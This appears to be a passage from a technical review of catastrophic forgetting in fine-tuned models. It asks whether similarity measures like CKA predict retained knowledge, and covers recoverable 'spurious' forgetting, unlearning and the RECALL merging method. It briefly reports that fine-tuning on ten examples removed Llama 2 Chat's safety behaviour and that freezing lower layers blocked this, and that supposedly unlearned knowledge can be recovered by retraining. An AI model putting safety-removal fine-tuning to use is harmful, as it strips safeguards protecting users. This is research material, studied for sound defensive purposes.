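The settings within each of Xia's groups differed mainly in learning rate. With full fine-tuning on land use, retention fell from 55.0% at the lowest rate to 3.7% at the highest. Retention fell steadily as the rate rose in three of the four groups, so the learning rate alone would have ranked the four settings in each of those groups perfectly. In the fourth group, LoRA on pets, nearly all knowledge was retained at every rate. CKA has an advantage when the methods differ. On land use, LoRA at its selected settings used ten times the learning rate of full fine-tuning and still retained twice as much, and CKA ranked the two correctly.

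A high learning rate could lower similarity and cause forgetting through separate mechanisms. Similarity would then predict forgetting across runs with different learning rates, even if the change in representations didn't cause the forgetting. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) showed in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* that the learning rate affects both in language models. They fine-tuned four 1-billion-parameter models on conversations and compared checkpoints that had reached the same training loss. Checkpoints trained with higher learning rates scored lower on six general tests, and their hidden states had moved further from the base model's.

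Rofin and colleagues measured movement with principal angles. They found the $k$ directions in which each model's centred hidden states vary most, and calculated the average angle between the two sets:

$$\mathrm{MPA}=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\arccos\,\sigma_i\!\left(Q_{\text{base}}Q_{\text{FT}}^{\top}\right)$$

The rows of each $Q$ are the directions, and $\sigma_i$ is the $i$-th singular value. The average is 0 if the two models use the same $k$-dimensional space, even if the vectors have moved within it. CKA was also tried, but its changes during training were too noisy to be useful, which is a reason for caution about applying the CLIP result to language models.

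Their explanation is that doubling a step roughly doubles the change in angle but less than doubles the fall in the loss. Suppose a small step lowers the loss by 1 and turns the space by 0.01 radians, and a step twice as large lowers the loss by 1.5 and turns the space by 0.02. Lowering the loss by 3 then takes either three small steps, which turn the space by 0.03 radians in total, or two large ones, which turn it by 0.04. The model trained with large steps ends up further from the base model without having learned more.

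Rofin and colleagues think high learning rates cause forgetting by making the features drift, with more drift leaving less of the base model's knowledge intact. That is plausible, but the same results would appear if high learning rates caused drift and forgetting separately. A better test would hold the learning rate fixed and vary the data order or random seed. If drift still predicted forgetting among those runs, the learning rate could not be the whole explanation. Xia's within-group correlations don't settle this, because each group combined four learning rates.

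A high learning rate does not always cause forgetting. Marek and colleagues trained small language models on English and then on Spanish until all reached the same Spanish loss. Lower learning rates preserved more English but took many more steps. When they mixed old text or model-generated text into the Spanish training, a high learning rate caused little forgetting. Comparing those models' hidden states before and after the Spanish training would help show whether similarity tracks retention or the learning rate, since similarity might drop at a high learning rate even when the model retains its English.

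The effect of the learning rate also complicates comparisons between SFT and reinforcement learning. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) used SFT to train Qwen2.5-7B to use software tools at two settings. The run with a lower learning rate and smaller batches scored 1.03 percentage points lower on the new task but 9.27 points higher on old ones. On chemistry questions, choosing settings by new-task accuracy alone, rather than by performance on both new and old tasks, raised the new-task score by 2.2 points but lowered the old-task score by 7.1. With settings chosen for both, SFT was competitive with self-distillation, an on-policy method, on two of three tasks. On the third, legal questions, SFT lost 9.9 points of old performance, compared with 5.4 for self-distillation.

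So the CKNNA gap between 0.94 and 0.56 in *RL's Razor* may partly reflect how aggressively the SFT model was trained. The paper tested SFT at a range of learning rates and batch sizes, but models with the same new-task accuracy can still differ in retention, as the tool-use runs show. Measuring CKNNA for a less aggressively trained SFT model with nearly the same accuracy would show how much of the gap is due to the training method.

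### The closest tests in language models

No comparable test of CKA across many language-model runs appears to exist. In the closest study, *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, Wu (2026) taught a 125-billion-parameter Qwen model the word forms of seven languages in sequence and compared three ways of updating it. The first trained the same LoRA adapters throughout, the second trained new adapters for each language and merged them into the weights, and the third changed only a lookup table indexed by short token sequences.

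Wu measured drift as the size of the change in the final hidden state, relative to its original size. Wu compared against the base model for mathematics and code, and against the model just after it learned the language in question for each language.

| What training updated | Drift on maths and code | Drift on earlier languages | Rise in loss on earlier languages | CKA on maths | Maths accuracy (base 55.5%) |
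|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 21% | 39% | 0.31 | 0.63 | 53.1% |
| Shared LoRA | 68% | 38% | 0.30 | 0.37 | 25.0% |
| Merged LoRA | 50% | 30% | 0.16 | 0.13 | 73.4% |

Drift on mathematics and code did not predict how much of the languages the model forgot. The lookup table had by far the least drift on general text but forgot as much as shared LoRA. Drift on each language's own inputs predicted forgetting much better. Its rank correlation with the rise in loss was 0.85 over 18 combinations of language and method, and 0.71 in a similar experiment with Llama-3-8B. Random Wikipedia paragraphs may therefore be poor inputs for predicting whether a model has kept a particular skill.

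The correlation of 0.85 holds within each method. Calculated from Wu's figures for the six earlier languages, it is 0.89 for the lookup table and 0.83 for each kind of LoRA. But the first two languages, Northern Sami and Navajo, were followed by the most training, and with few exceptions they had both the most drift and the largest losses. A developer choosing among methods would care more about the order within each language. Ranking the three methods by drift gave the correct order for three of the six languages. For Armenian, the lookup table had the most drift but the smallest rise in loss. The experiment used a single random seed and one order of languages, so the 18 combinations come from only three training sequences.

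CKA was a poor predictor of retained accuracy on mathematics. Merged LoRA had the lowest CKA, 0.13, and the largest improvement in accuracy, while shared LoRA had a higher CKA and lost more than half of the base model's accuracy. Much of this probably came from changes in how the models presented their answers. The scoring program could not find a final answer in 56 of the base model's 128 responses, 96 of shared LoRA's and 33 of merged LoRA's. The lookup table had the highest CKA, and its accuracy was close to the base model's. In this one case, accuracy changed little when CKA was high and changed a lot, in either direction, when it was low.

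Joshi and colleagues looked for a way to detect forgetting without testing old abilities. They tracked the loss on the new task and several measures of how much the weights changed, but found no noticeable difference between runs that forgot catastrophically and runs that didn't. They describe finding such a method as an open question. They also found that a few tests of old abilities can replace many. Three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, mathematics and refusal of harmful requests, led to the same choice of settings as all nine of their categories for both training methods on the tool-use and legal tasks. A similarity score would have to compete with these benchmarks, and its main advantage would be for abilities that no benchmark covers.

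## When answers are lost but representations remain

A fine-tuned model can keep a fact in its hidden states and still give the wrong answer. Several experiments have measured how long this lasts and what ends it. In most of them, the model stopped answering correctly early in fine-tuning, but the information stayed in its hidden states much longer and could often be recovered.

### A grammar with half its rules removed

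Luo and colleagues used an artificial language so that they would know exactly what a model had learned and what fine-tuning left out. Each 16-token sentence comes from a hidden tree, in which one symbol at the top expands into a pair of symbols, each of those expands into another pair, and so on for four levels. In the smallest version, each of 24 symbols can expand into any of six interchangeable pairs, much as "fast" and "at speed" can express the same idea. No two symbols share a pair, so every valid sentence has only one possible tree. The grammar allows about 11 trillion sentences, far too many for a transformer with 12.6 million weights to memorise.

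After the model had learned the grammar, the researchers deleted half of every symbol's pairs at every level and continued training on sentences built from the other half. This training included no old sentences, no explicit penalty for using a deleted pair, and no new rules that could overwrite what the model knew.

They followed the deleted rules in three ways:

- They let the model write sentences, worked out the tree behind each one, and counted how often it used a deleted rule. The rate at the start was about one half.
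- They took a sentence made from kept pairs, swapped one pair for a deleted synonym, and compared the hidden states from which the model predicts the last token.
- They measured how well the model predicted an ending that followed the kept rules when the earlier part of the sentence used deleted ones.

The score for the swap is

$$q^R=\frac{1}{d}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\hat h(x)\cdot\hat h(Rx)\right]$$

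where $x$ is the original sentence, $Rx$ is the version with the swap, $\hat h$ is the final hidden state with each coordinate standardised, and $d$ is the number of coordinates. A value near 1 means that the model represents the deleted pair in the same way as its synonym. Swapping in a different symbol gives a lower value, which serves as the baseline for a model that no longer recognises the synonym.

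$q^R$ compares the hidden states of two sentences inside one model, whereas CKA here compares a base model with its fine-tuned version. If fine-tuning moved both sentences' hidden states in the same way, CKA could fall while $q^R$ stayed at 1. The results are therefore direct evidence about whether a model keeps a piece of knowledge, but only indirect evidence about CKA.

The model's use of deleted rules fell to near zero at every level, starting with the lowest. At that point $q^R$ was still close to 1, and it began to fall only after orders of magnitude more training steps. Luo and colleagues found the same pattern with a linear probe. They trained it to identify symbols from kept pairs alone, and it still identified them from deleted pairs. The model also kept making good predictions after a context written in deleted rules, until about the time $q^R$ fell.

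Supplying the first half of a sentence from the full grammar did not bring the old behaviour back. The model usually interpreted that half well enough to write a matching second half, but it built the second half almost entirely from kept rules. It still used the knowledge for reading, so a developer who tested only comprehension would have missed the loss.

### Steady updates and accumulated noise

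The two kinds of forgetting depend differently on the learning rate $\eta$. Luo and colleagues trained with Adam, an optimiser that scales each update so that a weight moves by roughly $\eta$ per step, however large or small the gradient is. If the gradient keeps pointing the same way, the movements add up, and after $t$ steps the weight has moved by $\eta t$. It covers a distance $D$ in

$$t_{\text{steady}}=\frac{D}{\eta}$$

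steps. If the updates are noise, their signs vary and they partly cancel. Write the movement as $\eta\sum_i\epsilon_i$, where each $\epsilon_i$ is +1 or −1 at random. Its average square is $\eta^2t$, so the typical distance is $\eta\sqrt t$, and covering $D$ takes

$$t_{\text{noise}}=\left(\frac{D}{\eta}\right)^2$$

steps. With a learning rate of 0.0001, a weight needs 100 steady steps to move by 0.01, but about 10,000 noisy ones. Tripling the learning rate makes the steady movement three times as fast and the noisy movement nine times as fast.

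In runs at three learning rates $\eta$, from 0.00003 to 0.0003, the time to suppress the deleted rules was proportional to $1/\eta$, and the time to lose their representations was proportional to $1/\eta^2$. This is expected if consistent pressure from the training data changed the model's output while random variation between batches gradually degraded the representations. Late in training, the distance of the weights from their pretrained values also grew as $\sqrt t$, as expected from accumulated noise. At a tenth of the learning rate, suppression therefore takes ten times as long and representational loss a hundred times as long, so the interval between them grows even relative to the suppression time.

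Another experiment tested whether continued pressure against the deleted rules destroyed their representations. The researchers changed the loss to ignore any wrong token whose score was already more than 8 nats below the highest. Use of the deleted rules then levelled off at a small value, but $q^R$ declined on the same schedule as before, which is good evidence that the noise caused the decline.

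Rules higher in the tree were also suppressed more slowly. A rule at level $\ell$ affects the next token through about $m_{\text{keep}}^{\ell}$ possible expansions, where $m_{\text{keep}}$ is the number of pairs kept for each symbol. Averaging over them leaves a signal of size $1/m_{\text{keep}}^{\ell/2}$, so the suppression time should grow as $m_{\text{keep}}^{\ell/2}$. With three pairs kept, top-level rules should take about five times as long to disappear from the output as bottom-level ones. The measured curves fit this well, although Luo and colleagues can fully justify the argument only for the lowest level.

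Two changes to training altered the slow loss without affecting the fast one. Weight decay shrinks every weight by a fraction $\eta\lambda$ at each step, which moves it most of the way to zero over about $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and $\lambda=0.1$, that is 100,000 steps. When this time was shorter than the time noise needed to do its damage, weight decay destroyed the representations sooner. The other change pulled each weight back towards its pretrained value $\theta_0$:

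$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\lambda(\theta_0-\theta)$$

A weak pull toward the pretrained weights delayed the loss of the representations. A strong enough pull prevented it for the whole run, and probe accuracy stayed close to 1. But the model stopped using the deleted rules just as quickly, and hardly used them afterwards.

The researchers also resumed training on the full grammar to see how quickly the deleted rules would return. If they did this before the representations decayed, the model relearned the upper three levels much faster than a new model learned them. After the decay, most of this advantage had gone. But relearning had already begun to slow down while the probe was still nearly perfect, because further fine-tuning made the deleted rules less and less probable and retraining had to undo that first. Rules at the lowest level always took longer to relearn than to learn from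 scratch, even with their representations intact. (The relearning test used a single random seed.)

Fine-tuning that contradicts old knowledge may damage representations sooner than fine-tuning that only omits some of it. When Luo and colleagues replaced one level's rules with new ones, the hidden states soon became less sensitive to many of the affected symbols, and the model then had to relearn the structure level by level. But their probe used the new grammar, so it does not show how much information about the old rules survived.

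### English after French

The same researchers tested natural language with a 34-million-parameter transformer. They pretrained it on documents in which each sentence was in English or French at random, then fine-tuned it on English alone. It had almost stopped writing French long before step 100.

To measure how much French the model retained, they compared its hidden state at the end of a sentence with its hidden state for the same sentence with the middle words shuffled. If the two become alike, the model no longer distinguishes a meaningful sentence from a jumble. The French states became alike only after about 100 steps. Before then, a relevant French passage helped the model predict the next sentence as much as an English one did. By the end of fine-tuning, it helped barely more than an unrelated passage.

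Relearning followed the same pattern. After 100 steps of English-only training, the model recovered its French almost immediately once it was trained on bilingual text again. After 1,000 steps or more, it needed nearly as long to recover French as a model trained only on English needed to learn it for the first time. The model trained only on English still learned French faster than one starting from random weights, so part of any quick recovery comes from what the languages share rather than from remembered French.

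The results were similar when the model kept French instead of English, and when the languages were English and Turkish. But the interval in which French was absent from the output but easy to recover was much shorter than with the artificial grammar. At about 33,000 tokens per step, 100 steps is 3.3 million tokens, which many fine-tuning runs exceed. Whether large models have a longer interval is unclear. When Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to use a single code formatting style, they found a similar separation only in limited cases.

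### From pseudo-forgetting to spurious forgetting

Researchers had suspected for some time that fine-tuning can make knowledge inaccessible as well as erase it. Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024) proposed in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* that a model implicitly infers which task a prompt poses, and that fine-tuning biases this inference towards the fine-tuning tasks. A prompt that looks less like the fine-tuning data can then bring back an ability that seemed lost.

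In *Pattern Shifting or Knowledge Losing?*, published the same year, Zhang, Cao and colleagues tried to reverse the effect with training instead of prompts. They tuned Llama 2 models on instructions for ten passes through the data. After each pass, they briefly trained a copy of the model on ordinary web text, using passages that Llama already predicted well so that the copy would learn little new. Early in instruction tuning, this extra training restored scores on MMLU and ARC, two tests of general knowledge, to the base model's level or above. Later in tuning, it still raised the scores, but not to the base model's level. They called the recoverable loss pseudo-forgetting and the rest actual forgetting.

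Their experiment shows that a single run can produce both kinds of loss, but the 7-billion-parameter model's MMLU scores differed by at most about six points. A base model given the same extra web text would also have been a fairer standard than the original, since the text itself could have raised scores.

Zheng and colleagues, who introduced the term "spurious forgetting" in 2025, ran a stricter test. They invented 200,000 people, each with a birthday, birth city, university, field of study, employer and work city. They trained a model on statements about 100,000 of them, then trained it to answer questions about the same people. When they next trained it on 20,000 new people, accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps.

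To find out what had survived, the researchers retrained copies of the model saved throughout this training, each on questions about half of the original people, and tested them on the other half. One person's birthday can't be worked out from another's, so correct answers on the second half must have come from knowledge already stored in the model. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for the copy saved after 150 steps and to 96% for the one saved at the end.

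Zheng and colleagues also tracked how far the direction of greatest variation in each layer's hidden states moved. It moved noticeably during the collapse, but later training moved it almost all the way back. Comparing that direction only before and after the new training would therefore have shown almost no change, even though the model answered only 11% of the original questions correctly.

Their explanation is that the new training changed the weights in directions the old features did not use. Suppose a layer turns inputs $X$ into $WX$, and training adds $\Delta W$ with $W^\top\Delta W=0$. Then

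$$(WX)^\top(\Delta W X)=X^\top W^\top\Delta W X=0$$

so the change is perpendicular to the old output. The old features are still there, and a decoder that ignored the added directions could still read them. The later layers may not ignore them, which is how answers can change while the features survive. The proof covers a simplified network without attention, and the researchers found weight changes close to this pattern mainly in the lowest layers.

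They therefore tried freezing the lowest layers and the input embeddings while the model learned about the new people. The table compares this with other methods, all of which reached over 99% accuracy on the new people.

| Method | Accuracy on the original people |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 11.2% |
| Penalising changes to important weights (EWC) | 13.5% |
| Replaying examples the model generated itself | 18.9% |
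| Subtracting the early weight changes | 22.6% |
| Freezing the lowest 7 layers and stopping early | 44.2% |
| Replaying 20% of the old data | 76.9% |

Freezing was the best method that needed no old data, but more than half of the answers were still missing. Retraining could recover nearly all of them. Freezing can also make learning harder. When LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct learned a series of edited facts, freezing one layer after the first batch raised the success rate from 62% to 71%, but freezing six layers from the start lowered it to 51%.

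Freezing layers worked best when the new data required little new knowledge. Training Llama 2 Chat to obey every instruction, using ten examples, cut its safety score from 100% to 0%, and training it on ten examples of refusals brought the score back to about 99%. Freezing the lowest six layers during the harmful training kept the attack success rate to about 1%. Ten examples are unlikely to have erased everything the model learned from safety training.

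### A shift that hides many facts at once

Palit and colleagues have since explained how brief training can make thousands of facts unavailable at once. In their experiment with invented biographies, the model first learned about two groups of people with no answers in common. No town, for example, was home to people from both groups. Fine-tuning then introduced new people whose answers all came from the second group's set, and only the model's recall of facts about the first group collapsed.

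The answers were lost because the hidden states for the old facts underwent a shared shift. Suppose that, when asked for Ilse Varnholt's home town, the base model gives Corrow a score of 8 and Tarn Abbey a score of 5. Fine-tuning on people from Tarn Abbey and nearby towns then adds 4 to the scores of all those towns whenever a question asks for a home town, which raises Tarn Abbey to 9, above Corrow. The model starts giving the wrong home town for everyone from Corrow at once, but it still has all the information that distinguishes one person from another.

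When Palit and colleagues subtracted the average change in scores for each type of question, the collapse disappeared and only a slow decline remained. That decline came from changes specific to each fact, which kept growing after the average change had begun to shrink.

The common shift shrank because of normalisation, which fixes the length of the final hidden state before the model chooses a token. With the length fixed, a larger common shift makes the part that identifies an individual smaller. This helps early in fine-tuning, when the model's guesses about each new person are wrong anyway. Once the model has learned the new people individually, the shift interferes with identifying them, so further training reduces it and the old facts partly return.

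Similarity measures would respond very differently to these changes. CKA centres the representations, so if it were computed only on questions about home towns, the common shift would hardly affect it, even when recall was at its lowest. CKA could later fall while recall improved, because the common shift would be shrinking while the shifts specific to each question grew. Raw distance would increase sharply with the common shift, but could not distinguish it from damage to individual facts.

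The effect also occurred in OLMo 2 1B, a model pretrained on real text. Palit and colleagues fine-tuned it on new facts and tracked its recall of 422 facts it already knew. When the new facts were about invented people with randomly chosen employers and cities, recall of the old facts dropped and then recovered. When the new facts were about real products and their manufacturers, recall never recovered. The researchers think recall stayed low because the type of product hints at the manufacturer, so the shared shift stays useful and training does not undo it.

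Even then, the model still stored most of the lost facts. When the researchers removed the strongest direction from the change in each weight matrix, the model recalled most of the old facts again. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. A decline in recall that continues to the end of training can therefore be mostly a loss of access to stored facts. The edit also removed some of what the model had just learned, so it is more useful as a test for hidden knowledge than as a repair.

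### Unlearning and the choice of layer

Machine unlearning aims to remove knowledge from a model, which gives researchers a reason to check whether any survives. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) applied several unlearning methods to the language models Yi-6B and Qwen-2.5-7B and compared hidden states with CKA and other measures. After a single request to forget a set of documents, the representations stayed largely intact. With one method, Yi-6B's accuracy on those documents fell from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%, depending on the learning rate, and brief retraining restored it to about 77%.

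The retraining used the same documents as the test, so some of the recovery may have been new learning. But Xu and colleagues also found that retraining on other text helped, though more slowly, which new learning alone would not easily explain. Zheng's experiment avoids the problem by testing on different people from those in the retraining data.

Repeated requests to forget could make the models fail on nearly everything. In some of these cases, retraining restored their performance, but changing the prompt, adding worked examples and reducing numerical precision did not. As with the artificial grammar, prompting was a poor test of whether the information remained. When the settings for forgetting were more aggressive, retraining failed too.

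The results of such checks depend heavily on the layer. Yong and colleagues removed one of ten classes from an image classifier and compared the result with classifiers retrained from scratch without that class. The original classifier recognised the class 98.7% of the time, yet its CKA with a retrained classifier was about 0.9 at the first three of the four layers they tested. A comparison at those layers would hardly have distinguished a model that could recognise the class from one trained without it.

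Only the layer just before the output clearly separated the models. The table shows each model's CKA with retrained classifiers at that layer, measured on images of the removed class. It also shows how well a new linear probe could identify those images, and how many passes over five of them the model needed to recognise the class again.

| Model | Accuracy on the removed class | New probe | CKA with retrained classifiers | Passes to relearn |
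|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 98.2% | 0.58 | – |
| Retrained without the class | 0% | 45.1% | 0.80 | 44–48 |
| SSD | 0% | 70.2% | 0.60 | 25–35 |
| POUR-D | 0.02% | 70.2% | 0.63 | 15–16 |
| SCRUB | 0% | 46.0% | 0.52 | 4–5 |
| Amnesiac | 0% | 74.7% | 0.09 | Not reached |

SSD, POUR-D, SCRUB and Amnesiac are unlearning methods. Three of the ten retrained classifiers and one of three POUR-D runs never relearned the class. The retrained classifiers provide a baseline of 45%, the share of images a probe identified from features learned entirely on other classes. A success rate of 70% is therefore evidence that about 25 points come from surviving information.

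The other columns rank the models differently by how much they had kept. Amnesiac had the highest probe accuracy of the four methods but never relearned the class. SCRUB relearned it fastest but lost the ability to recognise any other class in the process. These results come from image classifiers with a whole class removed, so they may not carry over to facts in a language model. They do show that information a probe can read is not always easy to bring back into use.

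### Large internal changes with little effect on output

Representations can also keep decaying after a model's behavior has stabilized. Late in the artificial-grammar experiment, the model's sentences had long followed the kept rules, and it predicted such sentences almost as well as possible, but its representations of the deleted rules were still decaying. A test limited to the fine-tuning task would have missed this change.

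In a larger-scale example, *The Internal–Output Decorrelation*, Blackwell used LoRA to fine-tune Llama models with 3 to 70 billion parameters for 50 steps on each of four small collections of text. Blackwell measured internal change using crosscoder features and output change using the KL divergence between next-token predictions. In the 70-billion-parameter model, training on advertising copy produced the largest internal change (a peak ratio of 340) but the smallest output change (a KL of 0.48). Training on instructions produced the smallest internal change (a ratio of 40) and the largest output change (a KL of 1.41).

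The rank correlation between internal and output change was −0.80, but it comes from only four models. Random orderings would produce a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, a third of the time. The result also depended on the measure. In the late layers, CKA ranked the instruction-tuned model as the most changed, as did the ranking by output change. Blackwell's result is better evidence that crosscoders and CKA detect different kinds of change than that internal and output change generally move in opposite directions.

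### When a high score means recoverable knowledge

Wang (2025), in *Real-Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning*, tried to use a fixed threshold to separate recoverable forgetting from real loss. When performance drops, the forgetting counts as true if the average hidden state has moved by more than 0.3, and as spurious if it has moved less and the first token of the answer has gone wrong. Wang reports identifying the type with 86–91% accuracy across Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion parameters.

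But if we define true forgetting by distance, agreement with that definition can't show that distance predicts recovery. Palit and colleagues found a common shift in the average hidden state. A large shift of this kind would count as true forgetting, even though subtracting it brings the facts back. A distance threshold would be more convincing if it predicted which models recovered after brief retraining, when tested on facts left out of the retraining.

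A high similarity score is reasonable evidence of recoverable knowledge when the inputs require recalling the relevant facts, models with and without those facts would differ at the layer being compared, and a new probe can still read the facts for people it was not trained on. If recall of many unrelated facts drops together within a few hundred steps, a shared loss of access is likely, whereas erosion of the information is more likely if facts disappear gradually and one at a time.

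A developer can test this by retraining a copy of the model on some of the old questions and then asking it the others. The developer needs to know the answers to these questions, but the questions don't have to cover everything the model knew. If the copy recovers the answers it wasn't retrained on, including Ilse Varnholt's home town, the original facts were still stored, and the developer can plan a short repair instead of teaching the model those facts again.

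A high similarity score does not help someone who needs a correct answer from the model as it stands. At the end of the biography experiment by Zheng and colleagues, 96% of the original answers were recoverable, but the model gave only 11% of them. Rewording the question may bring some answers back, but it did not restore deleted rules in the artificial grammar or help language models damaged by repeated unlearning. A developer therefore has to test a fine-tuned model's answers before deploying it, however closely its hidden states match those of the base model.

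## Whether keeping representations close to the base model preserves knowledge

Similarity could predict retention without helping to cause it. For example, a low learning rate may keep both the hidden states and the answers close to the base model's, and forcing the hidden states to stay close would then preserve no additional knowledge. This matters because several training and merging methods use representation alignment, which keeps a model's hidden states near the base model's, to preserve knowledge.

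### What closeness can guarantee

A model can become much less similar to its base model without losing anything. In Llama and similar models, each MLP has three matrices. $W_u$ computes a value for each of the MLP's inner units, $W_g$ controls how much of each value passes through, and $W_d$ turns the results into an update for the residual stream:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(xW_g)\odot xW_u\big)W_d$$

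SiLU is a fixed smooth curve. As *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) sets out, one can multiply a unit's column of $W_u$ by any nonzero number and divide its row of $W_d$ by the same number, and the output stays the same for every input. Suppose two inner units take the values of the four base vectors in the earlier examples. Multiplying the first unit by 0.1 and the second by 10 again gives a linear CKA of 0.02 between the old and new values, but if $W_d$ undoes both changes, the model's answers are identical. (Scaling $W_g$ would change the output, as *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) points out, because SiLU is not proportional to its input.)

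The example proves that similarity isn't necessary for retention, but it applies only to units inside the MLP. The residual stream receives the same update, so comparing hidden states after each layer would still give a perfect score. The rescaled model would also respond differently to further training. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) shows that the gradients for the two sets of weights change in opposite directions. In a single-seed test in *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026), a rescaled 48-layer model had a perplexity 34.78 higher after ordinary training than after training with a method that compensates for the rescaling.

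Hidden states in the residual stream can also move far from the base model's with little apparent loss of knowledge. *DLLM-JEPA* (2026) fine-tuned LLaDA-8B, a language model that fills in masked tokens, on school mathematics. When a training objective defined on hidden representations was added, the hidden states drifted 3.6 times as far from the base model's as they did under ordinary fine-tuning. The model still scored 57.5% on MMLU, compared with 57.9% after ordinary fine-tuning and 57.4% for the base model. The test had only 500 questions, so it could easily have missed a small loss or the loss of rare facts.

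High similarity doesn't guarantee retention either, since the final matrix comes after every hidden state. If each town's name is a single token and fine-tuning swaps that matrix's rows for "Corrow" and "Tarn Abbey", the model will answer "Tarn Abbey" when asked where Ilse Varnholt came from. (Some models reuse the final matrix to turn input tokens into vectors. In those models, the swap would also change the hidden states for text that names either town.)

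If the final matrix doesn't change, a small enough distance at the last layer does protect an answer. Write $w_C$ and $w_T$ for the rows for Corrow and Tarn Abbey, and $h$ and $h'$ for the final normalised hidden states before and after fine-tuning. Corrow's lead changes by

$$(w_C-w_T)\cdot(h'-h)\le\lVert w_C-w_T\rVert\,\lVert h'-h\rVert$$

in size. If its lead was 3 and the two rows are 2 apart, Corrow stays ahead of Tarn Abbey as long as the hidden state moves by less than 1.5. CKA provides no such guarantee, because it ignores rotations that could change every token's score. The guarantee also says little about the value of representation alignment in general, since holding the last hidden state still is almost the same as holding the outputs still. What remains to be tested is whether closeness in earlier layers helps too.

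### RECALL and its merging weights

RECALL, the method by Wang and colleagues, uses representational similarity to decide how to merge a fine-tuned model with others that share its architecture. It needs no data from old tasks:

1. Fine-tune the base model on a new task.
2. Run the new task's training examples through the fine-tuned model, average each example's hidden states over its tokens, and cluster the results. For each layer, keep the 20 examples nearest the cluster centres as "typical samples".
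3. Run the typical samples through every model. At each layer $i$, calculate the mean RBF similarity $S_i^q$, with $\sigma=1$, between the fine-tuned model and each model $q$, including the fine-tuned model itself.
4. Turn the similarities into weights that add up to 1, using the softmax function:

$$w_i^q=\frac{\exp(S_i^q)}{\sum_p\exp(S_i^p)}$$

5. Average the models' parameters at each layer with these weights.

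Wang and colleagues fine-tuned five copies of Llama-2-7B-chat, each on one task: judging the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), answering questions about a passage (SQuAD2.0), translating English into French (IWSLT2017), answering English-exam reading questions (RACE), or answering medical exam questions (MedMCQA). They merged each copy with the base model and tested each merged model on all five tasks, giving 25 scores per merging method. Merging with RECALL gave an average score of 45.00, compared with 40.77 for the fine-tuned copies without merging. The best competing merging method, DARE+Avg, averaged 42.34. It randomly drops part of the fine-tuning change before averaging.

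The base model classified 87.96% of film reviews correctly. SFT on medical questions cut this to 9.91%, and merging with RECALL raised it to 70.32%.

It may seem that RECALL preserved this ability by bringing the model closer to the base model, but its formula suggests otherwise. With only two models, the fine-tuned model's similarity to itself is always 1. If its similarity to the base model at some layer is $S$, the base model's weight there is

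$$w_{\text{base}}=\frac{e^S}{e^S+e}=\frac{1}{1+e^{1-S}}$$

RECALL gives the base model a weight of 0.50 when the layers match perfectly and 0.27 when their similarity is 0, so it restores the least of the base model in the layers that fine-tuning changed most. Equal averaging uses 0.50 everywhere, so in every layer its weights are at least as close to the base model's as RECALL's are. Yet equal averaging got 0.11% of the film reviews right (one of 872), so closeness to the base model's weights can't explain RECALL's advantage. RECALL's merged hidden states might still be closer to the base model's, because a network does not respond linearly to changes in its weights. But RECALL calculates similarity only before merging and doesn't optimise the similarity of the result.

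The weights may also depend very little on the details of the hidden states. With $\sigma=1$, the base model gets a weight of 0.40 when the two models' hidden states are a distance of 1 apart, and 0.271 when they are 3 apart. Changing each of 4,096 coordinates by 0.05 moves a hidden state by 3.2. If the hidden states are farther apart than that in every late layer, the base model gets nearly the same weight in all of those layers. A fixed schedule that fell from 0.50 in the early layers to 0.27 in the late ones might therefore work just as well, without comparing hidden states. Equal averaging tests a single weight throughout the network, but only at 0.50. Two closer controls would be to use RECALL's own average weight in every layer and to shuffle its weights among the layers.

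The averages are also a poor measure of retention. The base model answered only 0.94% of the SQuAD2.0 questions correctly and scored 9.64 on translation, so higher scores on those tasks reflect new learning or transfer from another task. A fairer measure uses only the three tasks the base model could do (film reviews, RACE and MedMCQA) and excludes each model's score on the task it was trained on. This leaves 12 of the 25 scores. The table gives their average with and without the medical copy's film-review score.

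| Method | All 25 scores | Film reviews after medical training | 12 retention scores | The other 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 36.9 | 88.0 | 58.0 | 55.3 |
| SFT alone | 40.8 | 9.9 | 40.8 | 43.7 |
| Equal averaging | 36.8 | 0.1 | 40.5 | 44.1 |
| DARE+Avg | 42.3 | 24.4 | 48.0 | 50.1 |
| RECALL | 45.0 | 70.3 | 50.9 | 49.2 |

RECALL leads DARE+Avg on the 12 retention scores only because of one sentiment result. DARE+Avg is slightly ahead on the other 11. The sentiment result is hard to interpret because a model that guessed between "positive" and "negative" would be right about half the time, so a score near zero suggests answers in the wrong form. The medical copy had learned to answer with a single letter, so RECALL may have restored the right answer format rather than any lost knowledge of sentiment.

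When Wang and colleagues merged all five fine-tuned models, RECALL averaged 62.83, compared with 59.83 for equal averaging. Including the base model lowered RECALL's average to 56.93. Using CKA as the similarity measure gave 57.46, worse than equal averaging. Using Euclidean distance gave only 46.53, but the formula printed for those weights would give more weight to models less like the reference. If the experiment used that formula, this is some evidence that favouring similar models is better than favouring dissimilar ones. It doesn't show that similarity to the base model preserves knowledge, since the base model was not part of that merge.

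In another test, Wang and colleagues trained one model on the five tasks in turn and merged it with the previous version after each task. The final model classified 80.6% of film reviews correctly, compared with 14.8% for ordinary fine-tuning and 67.4% for EWC, which penalises changes to important weights. But it scored lowest of the three methods on SQuAD2.0 and on the medical questions.

### Training with a penalty on drift

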